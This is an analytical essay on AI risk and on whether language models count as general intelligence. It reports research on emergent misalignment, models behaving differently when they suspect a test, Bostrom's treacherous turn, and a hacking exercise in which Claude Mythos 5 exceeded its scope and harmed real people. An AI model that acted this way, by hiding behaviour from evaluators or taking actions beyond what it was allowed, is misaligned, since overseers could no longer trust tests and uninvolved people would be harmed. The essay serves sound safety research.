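Language models let researchers study how training in one area affects behaviour in others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on 8 selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

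*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each field and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

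Models that anyone can download behave similarly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four of them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 16.67 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42 percent from copies trained on good answers.

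A chess program trained on bad openings would just play bad chess, but an engineer who changes a general system in one area has to check the others too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment that narrow training can cause is broad but uneven, so a tester who asked only a few questions could miss it.

These results do not show that ordinary training often goes wrong in this way, because the researchers chose deliberately bad data, most of it written by language models. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect. The security-course result is less certain than the effect itself. In Nadaf's experiments with a smaller model, versions trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for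 versions trained on the course material.

### Looking for a system's aims

Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not explain how to verify what a system is trying to do, and they note that a complicated neural network may be nearly impossible to understand. Researchers can now do a little of this verification. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature sometimes revealed a problem before their ordinary tests did.

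Nadaf removed a related set of patterns throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. This would be a problem if that behaviour were something useful a company wanted to teach the model, rather than bad advice.

Both methods detect or prevent a kind of misbehaviour the researchers already knew about. An engineer verifying a new system's aims would also need to find problems that nobody had described.

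### Systems that suspect a test

Most evidence about the safety of AI models still comes from tests. Testing works well for a toaster, which heats bread the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A language model, however, may recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that a model often considers this possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

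Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects what its models do. An investigator examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43 percent of transcripts the score was 6 or higher, meaning the judge had linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because awareness would not harm a test if the model behaved the same way regardless.

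Narrow machines can also mislead inspectors. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, whereas a language model can recognise a likely test without anyone programming it to do so.

A model that suspects a test may also behave worse. In a hacking exercise in July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and ran the model without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

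Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

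The incident supports Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that good behaviour in a general system depends on its judgement of consequences. A rule against harming real people is little use if the system wrongly decides that they are simulated. But AISI could have protected those people much more simply by switching off internet access, which it no longer leaves on by default. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are therefore too quick to conclude that, because nobody can list every safe action, designers must specify good behaviour by its consequences. A bank can limit how much money is in a new cashier's till without predicting everything the cashier might do. However, such limits also make a system less useful, since a model without internet access cannot book a flight.

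### What engineers can prove

Engineers can prove some properties rather than only test for them. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

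EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees are limited to 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally without crashing or misusing memory, provided the real computer behaves like the model of it used in the proofs.

*Risks of general artificial intelligence* reports that Omohundro wanted to use formal proofs to make AI systems safe. A proof covers every input within its limits, including inputs nobody has imagined, so unforeseen situations alone do not make a system impossible to verify. However, even a proven program may not do what its users want. An image library could meet its guarantee and still turn every photograph upside down. Engineers can state exactly what a crash is, but nobody has an exact definition of harm to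 humans, and proving that a general system is harmless would require one precise enough for a computer to check.

Claude is itself a general system, so people can use systems they cannot fully verify to help verify simpler ones.

### Narrow systems also fail unexpectedly

The toaster that burns a cloth is a narrow machine in a situation its designer did not foresee. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a more worrying example, in which a bank uses a program to assess mortgage applications. The program has no data on applicants' race, yet it accepts white applicants and rejects black applicants who appear equally qualified. An auditor might discover that a simple enough program uses addresses to identify people from poor areas, but if the program is a complicated neural network, the bank may never find out why it rejects those applicants.

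Narrow systems can be both harmful and hard to understand. But if a mortgage program can only recommend approval or rejection, an auditor can test it by submitting pairs of similar applications and comparing the results. It would be much harder to design a test for a system that might also write to customers, move money and negotiate with other banks.

Failures that are harder to foresee do not necessarily do more damage. A narrow program that controls a nuclear reactor could kill far more people than a general household robot, even if the robot's failures are harder to foresee.

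### Would better understanding make a system safer?

Generality might make some accidents less likely, because a system that knows more about people can work out what they want without detailed instructions. For example, a robot that understood what toast was for would not put a cloth in the toaster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky partly accept this. They think a trustworthy AGI would have to think like "a human engineer concerned about ethics".

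The research on emergent misalignment is somewhat encouraging, because good behaviour can also spread from one area to another. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned through training on flawed code and removed the misalignment by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples. They found that this could work even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment.

Understanding may not be enough, however. Mythos 5 could state that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out, which fits Bostrom's view that a system can know what is right without caring about it. It might also have failed to apply its knowledge during a long task, like a driver who knows the speed limit but forgets to check the speedometer. A more capable model might make fewer such mistakes, but it would not necessarily care about what is right.

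### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

In 2015, Goertzel agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence is probably possible, that machines may reach it by improving themselves, and that such machines will be very hard for people to predict. He only partly agreed that their goals would have little in common with human values, and he doubted that the result would be human extinction.

Goertzel's main objection was that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated the dangers of one design, a machine that maximizes a reward, as the dangers of AI in general. In one of Bostrom's examples, people tell a superintelligence to make them smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If they forbid it to interfere with their facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel thought such examples refuted simplistic ways of giving machines goals. He thought an AI that learned from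 living among people might absorb their values without anyone having to write them down, but he admitted that it could also learn the wrong lessons.

He also accused Bostrom of treating what is possible as likely. Most possible minds may be indifferent to humans, but engineers would not choose one at random. Bostrom argued that a "wide range" of goals would give a machine reason to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help achieve almost any goal. Goertzel asked whether "wide" means 90 percent of possible goals or 0.01 percent, and said nobody knows.

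Today's language models are in one respect closer to what Goertzel had in mind than to Bostrom's maximizer, because they first learn from a vast amount of human writing. But that writing includes stories of villainous characters and domination, which Vetter and colleagues found when they searched a million web documents for material that activated the features behind emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment without any rewards, by giving the model examples to imitate, so a system can go wrong without being a reward maximizer.

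Still, the misaligned models were not much like Bostrom's superintelligence, because most of their answers were not misaligned and OpenAI's researchers could correct the problem with a small amount of training. This is some support for Goertzel's view that the most extreme dangers depend on a particular design, but it is limited because these models were far less capable than a superintelligence and because rewarding models for wrong answers also caused misalignment.

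Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel suggested looking for this behaviour in systems less intelligent than humans. The proposal is sensible, but evaluation awareness makes it harder to carry out, since a model might cooperate because it recognises that it is being tested.

The two also disagreed about who should build AGI. Bostrom considered a tightly controlled international project whose scientists might have to work isolated from the rest of the world. Goertzel thought this was unrealistic and possibly dangerous. He preferred open-source projects such as his OpenCog, although he recognised that people with bad aims could copy the code. He also hoped that an early AGI could act as a "nanny", protecting humanity from other dangerous technologies while people developed more advanced AGI at a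 measured pace.

Goertzel admits that his probabilities are subjective, and thinks Bostrom's are too. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* argues that even a small chance of extinction justifies research into the risk, just as a 3 percent chance of a crash would make a passenger leave a plane. This argument is convincing as a reason to do the research but less so as a reason to stop building AGI, because the passenger would be safe at the airport, while Goertzel thinks humanity might face serious dangers without AGI's help.

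### Tool AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether people could avoid these dangers by building a tool instead of an agent. A route planner, for example, finds the best way to the airport but doesn't try to go there. A tool AI would be a far more capable program of the same kind, doing what its users asked without pursuing goals of its own.

Bostrom doubts that a general-purpose tool would be as safe as it sounds. With ordinary software, programmers usually understand the task and tell the program how to do it. A tool that could handle a very wide range of tasks would have to search for its own solutions, and might find one that met the stated requirements in a way nobody wanted. In his example, researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program's design worked as a radio receiver, picking up signals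 from nearby computers.

Bostrom's second worry is that the search itself might become dangerous. A powerful enough program might discover that it could search better with more computers, and make plans to get them. It would then be acting like an agent, although nobody meant to build one. He suggests it may be better to create agents on purpose than to let them emerge by accident.

AISI's hacking exercise resembles his first worry, since the task was limited but the model looked for solutions outside it. The exercise does not test the idea of a pure tool, because AISI had allowed Mythos 5 to act on the internet on its own. Claude's work on software libraries is closer to what supporters of tool AI want. If Claude writes a bad proof, the checking program rejects it and nobody is harmed.

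The same kind of general model can therefore work as an agent or as something like a tool, depending on what people let it do and how they check its output. Drexler's specialised services would also need checking. Someone who asks a tool AI for a business plan has no program that can certify the plan as harmless, so they must try to foresee its consequences before carrying it out.

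## Whether language models are narrow or general

Companies train language models mainly to predict the next word in a text, a task that seems as narrow as choosing a chess move, but people use the models to translate letters, fill in tax returns, write software and prove theorems. Whether these models count as narrow or general depends on the definition and on some evidence that nobody has yet collected.

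### One training task, many uses

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks predicting text is a special task because it can require many different abilities. A model needs some arithmetic, for example, to correctly continue "The train left Leeds at 9:15 and took three hours and ten minutes, so it arrived at". Other passages require knowledge of law, medicine or what makes people jealous. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Nature* in 2026.

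People can reason without language. Someone who can no longer speak or understand words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. The models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly, much as a person uses a calculator.

A system's training task is a poor guide to how much it can do. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and have children, but nobody calls people narrow for that reason. Language models are also no longer trained only on prediction. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company also used reinforcement learning to train the model.

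The breadth of the training text is a more serious reason for doubt. A model trained on text about nearly everything rarely faces a task unlike any covered in that text, so its wide range does not show that it can handle something new. Goertzel called the models of 2023 "closed-scope" for this reason.

### The definitions applied

The best models of late 2026 meet some of the definitions and not others.

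| Standard | Do the best language models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Doing a wide range of tasks | Yes, for work on a computer |
| Adapting to a new task without engineers | Partly: they adapt during a task but keep little afterwards |
| Goertzel (1993): achieving complex goals in complex environments | Yes |
| Wang and Goertzel (2012): generalizing to fundamentally new areas | Partly, and testers can hardly tell which areas are new to a model |
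| Bostrom and Müller: doing most professions as well as a typical human | Nobody has shown this, and physical jobs count against them |
| Bostrom: greatly outperforming the best humans in practically every field | No |
| *A Definition of AGI*: matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities | GPT-5 did not, and newer models have no published score |

The first verdict is the easiest to defend because OpenAI showed Astra working on a circuit board, a car transmission, a computer game, a legal document and a US tax form. Grouping these tasks into one domain, "using a computer", would also make accountancy and law one domain.

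Kriuk classified most language models as narrow because a human has to write each prompt, but this reasoning depends on whether writing a prompt counts as adapting the model. Writing a prompt is usually less like the work of IBM's engineers than like asking an assistant to book a flight instead of typing a letter, which does not require rebuilding the assistant.

Better evidence comes from the games in ARC-AGI-3. In one test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. In a maze full of guards, the model wrote a route-finding program, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Engineers would have had to do all of that for Deep Blue. Astra resembles the imaginary switchboard of narrow programs, which would count as an AGI by Goertzel's definition once it could keep writing new programs for unfamiliar tasks. The resemblance is incomplete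 because every ARC-AGI-3 game has the same simple format.

The fourth verdict is the hardest to settle. Although nobody had written about those particular games, people have written a great deal about mazes and guards. The first programmers of the 1940s had much less earlier work to draw on, and no model has yet started a field by itself, as they did.

### Professions and physical work

OpenAI's charter sets a standard close to Bostrom and Müller's, defining AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The most relevant measure for this definition is GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

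Other tests of office work only partly make up for this. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking firm, gave Astra 69 percent on its own version of AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while OpenAI's figure was 41.4 percent. Because the two versions gave such different results, neither figure is strong evidence of how many professions the model could take over.

Bostrom and Müller's standard also covers nursing and plumbing, so it matters whether a language model can control a body. Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks, and let them practise first. In November 2026 the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

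This result is better evidence of generality than of skill. A model that learned mostly from text could carry out tasks in a body, which Deep Blue could not do. But the model failed at four household tasks in ten, a rate that would be unacceptable in a human carer, and the test was a simulation, where a robot's fall cannot injure anyone.

How much credit the model deserves also depends on how engineers connect it to a robot. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained to move the robot. People also walk without consciously choosing the angle of each knee, but they learn to walk without an engineer.

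### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and leaves out physical skills. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of results from tests of mental ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
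|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage stand out. Those tasks include recalling the name of somebody met yesterday and sticking to a format the user explained earlier in the week. Developers get around the weakness by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

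These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of the gaps have probably closed. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which here means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Astra had to do a lot of that to finish the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The total score can also mislead. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that a system could score 90 percent and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing their simple average with a measure based on coherence. The choice of average matters a lot. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0, despite two years of obvious progress between them.

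The test is good at showing where a model falls short of a healthy, educated human, but a score below 100 percent does not show that the model is narrow. A well-educated blind adult could not get full marks, because visual processing makes up a tenth of the total, and neither could a professor who had lost the ability to form new memories. Both are clearly general intelligences by Goertzel's standard.

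### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious about Astra than some headlines suggested. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there" but leaving readers to decide for themselves. One of his reasons was Astra's skill at using a computer to fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than any person.

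Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less guarded, announcing AGI for the second time that year (TechSpot, 2026). The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which is better evidence of demand than of generality. TechSpot suspects that he is trying to sell chips, which may well be true but would not make him wrong.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions show the weakness of such claims. In addition to the definition in its charter, the company has defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans the systems must be smarter than, and at what. She also asks why economic value should decide whether a system is generally intelligent. The question is fair, because a machine that could do only one very profitable job would still be narrow.

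In response to the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, said he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but that claim is much stronger than the claim that Astra is general. Plenty of eight-year-olds in Helsinki speak better Finnish than most professors elsewhere, and that doesn't make the professors' intelligence any less general.

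Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's launch, AGI Society compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence and found impressive results on several of them. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

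AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions either. The missing results don't count against the model, but they mean that Brockman and Huang spoke before most of the evidence was available. Some of these results would be hard to get, because Astra would need a body to take the coffee test or attend school as a robot student.

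The Lovelace Test might add little even if someone ran it. Engineers do not fully understand how a large neural network produces any of its answers, so they would struggle to explain its poems, good or bad.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a more demanding test. They listed ten very different tasks and said that succeeding at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. In a reaction to Astra that appears in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. That judgment seems too strict, since one of the tasks is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close. Marcus makes a stronger point when he says he expects such models to do best where a computer can check the answer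 and to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, where most of the missing tests would take place.

AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to put it in a form that a computer could check. Somebody who credits "AI" with that proof, a Waymo car's driving and AlphaFold's protein structures is describing at least three systems, none of which can do all three things. A company could connect them, and the combination might then deserve to be called general. Until one does, listing their achievements together shows little about what any one of them can do.

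### Goertzel on creativity and learning

Goertzel has used Astra and is not persuaded. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. He had reached a similar verdict on GPT‑5 Pro a year earlier. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* reports that he called the model a remarkable technical achievement and used it to format research papers.

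The first half of Goertzel's complaint would not stop Astra from being an AGI, because a machine that could do everything he can do, and nothing more, would be as general as he is. To show that Astra falls short, he would have to name things he can do that it cannot. Creativity is his best candidate.

The view that language models are narrow is becoming harder to maintain in mathematics. OpenAI credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems, and one of the company's stronger models found the Navier–Stokes proof, though people may have supplied some of the ideas. Astra has also been inventive on a smaller scale without human help. According to ARC Prize, it made up a compact algebraic shorthand to track objects and plan its moves while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. This fits Wang and Goertzel's idea of creativity as carrying a method from one domain into another.

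Goertzel has a better case outside mathematics. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback, and reviewers scored the papers "reject" and "strong reject". Many human papers are also rejected, but the agents' trouble with choosing what to investigate fits the tests of research taste, in which models were much better at designing experiments than at picking worthwhile ideas.

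Goertzel sees learning as the other main gap. A few months before Astra came out, he listed in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* what an AGI would need beyond today's language models, including memory that lasts from one episode to the next, reasoning that can inspect its own steps, and a model of itself. He thought language models might be a key component of an AGI but not its main architecture, and that human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months or take three or four years.

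Astra can learn during a task. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it used fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level. It is less clear what it keeps afterwards. Models used to summarise a long job whenever they filled their context windows, and could lose details such as why an earlier repair had failed. OpenAI has since given Astra a way to keep notes throughout a programming job and search its earlier work, although the feature was experimental at launch.

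Goertzel would probably not be impressed, because he dismisses current methods as "context-window reconstruction dressed up as memory". But he and Pennachin also wrote that intelligence is about what a system does, not how it does it. By that standard, if Astra's notes made it as good at a job after a month as a human trainee, it would not matter that it relied on notes. People with severe amnesia rely on notebooks, though, and manage much less well than people who remember. A fair test would be to give a model and a trainee the same unfamiliar job for a month, without retraining the model, and see which improved more.

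### Bach on data and computing power

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how much data and computing power language models use. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet, or use vast computing power for even the simplest query. He would expect it to be more compact than people, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better.

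The evidence on computing power still favours him. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a person's brain uses in attempting one game would cost about 0.067 cents, which makes Astra roughly 500,000 times as expensive. This comparison overstates the difference in energy use, because OpenAI's price also covers chips, buildings and staff. But even if electricity were only a hundredth of the price, Astra would use about 5,000 times as much of it as a brain.

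Whether Astra needed less data than people depends on whether one counts what each had learned before the games. Astra needed less experience of each game than the human players did, but it had already been trained on far more text than any of them had read. The players also had years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what things are for.

Bach's standard describes a better machine than today's and would be a sensible aim for researchers, but it is too demanding as a test of general intelligence. People would fail it too, because they cannot be more compact than themselves. An inefficient system can still be general, as Legg and Hutter argued when they left efficiency out of their measure. ARC Prize gives Bach more support by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill "as efficiently as a human can", although it has mainly measured how efficiently systems use actions.

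### Mitchell on the term itself

Melanie Mitchell, who studies machine and human intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the question. In Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she said she was not fond of the term AGI because people had defined it in so many ways that it had almost lost its rigorous meaning. She also doubted that humans have general intelligence, since their abilities are suited to the environments they live in rather than to every possible environment.

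She still called ChatGPT more general than Deep Blue or AlphaGo, which makes sense only if generality comes in degrees. She added that ChatGPT certainly could not do the range of things that humans can do, such as fixing plumbing. Language models have since caught up with humans on much office work, but a robot that succeeds at 61 percent of simulated tasks is not yet reliable enough to do plumbing.

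She also predicted that people would try to redefine AGI "into existence". Huang and Brockman did not go that far, since neither offered a definition, but the consultancy Forrester came closer. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* cites the firm's earlier forecast that the first stage, "competent AGI", would work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. For most of the term's history, a system limited to one domain was the standard example of narrow AI rather than AGI.
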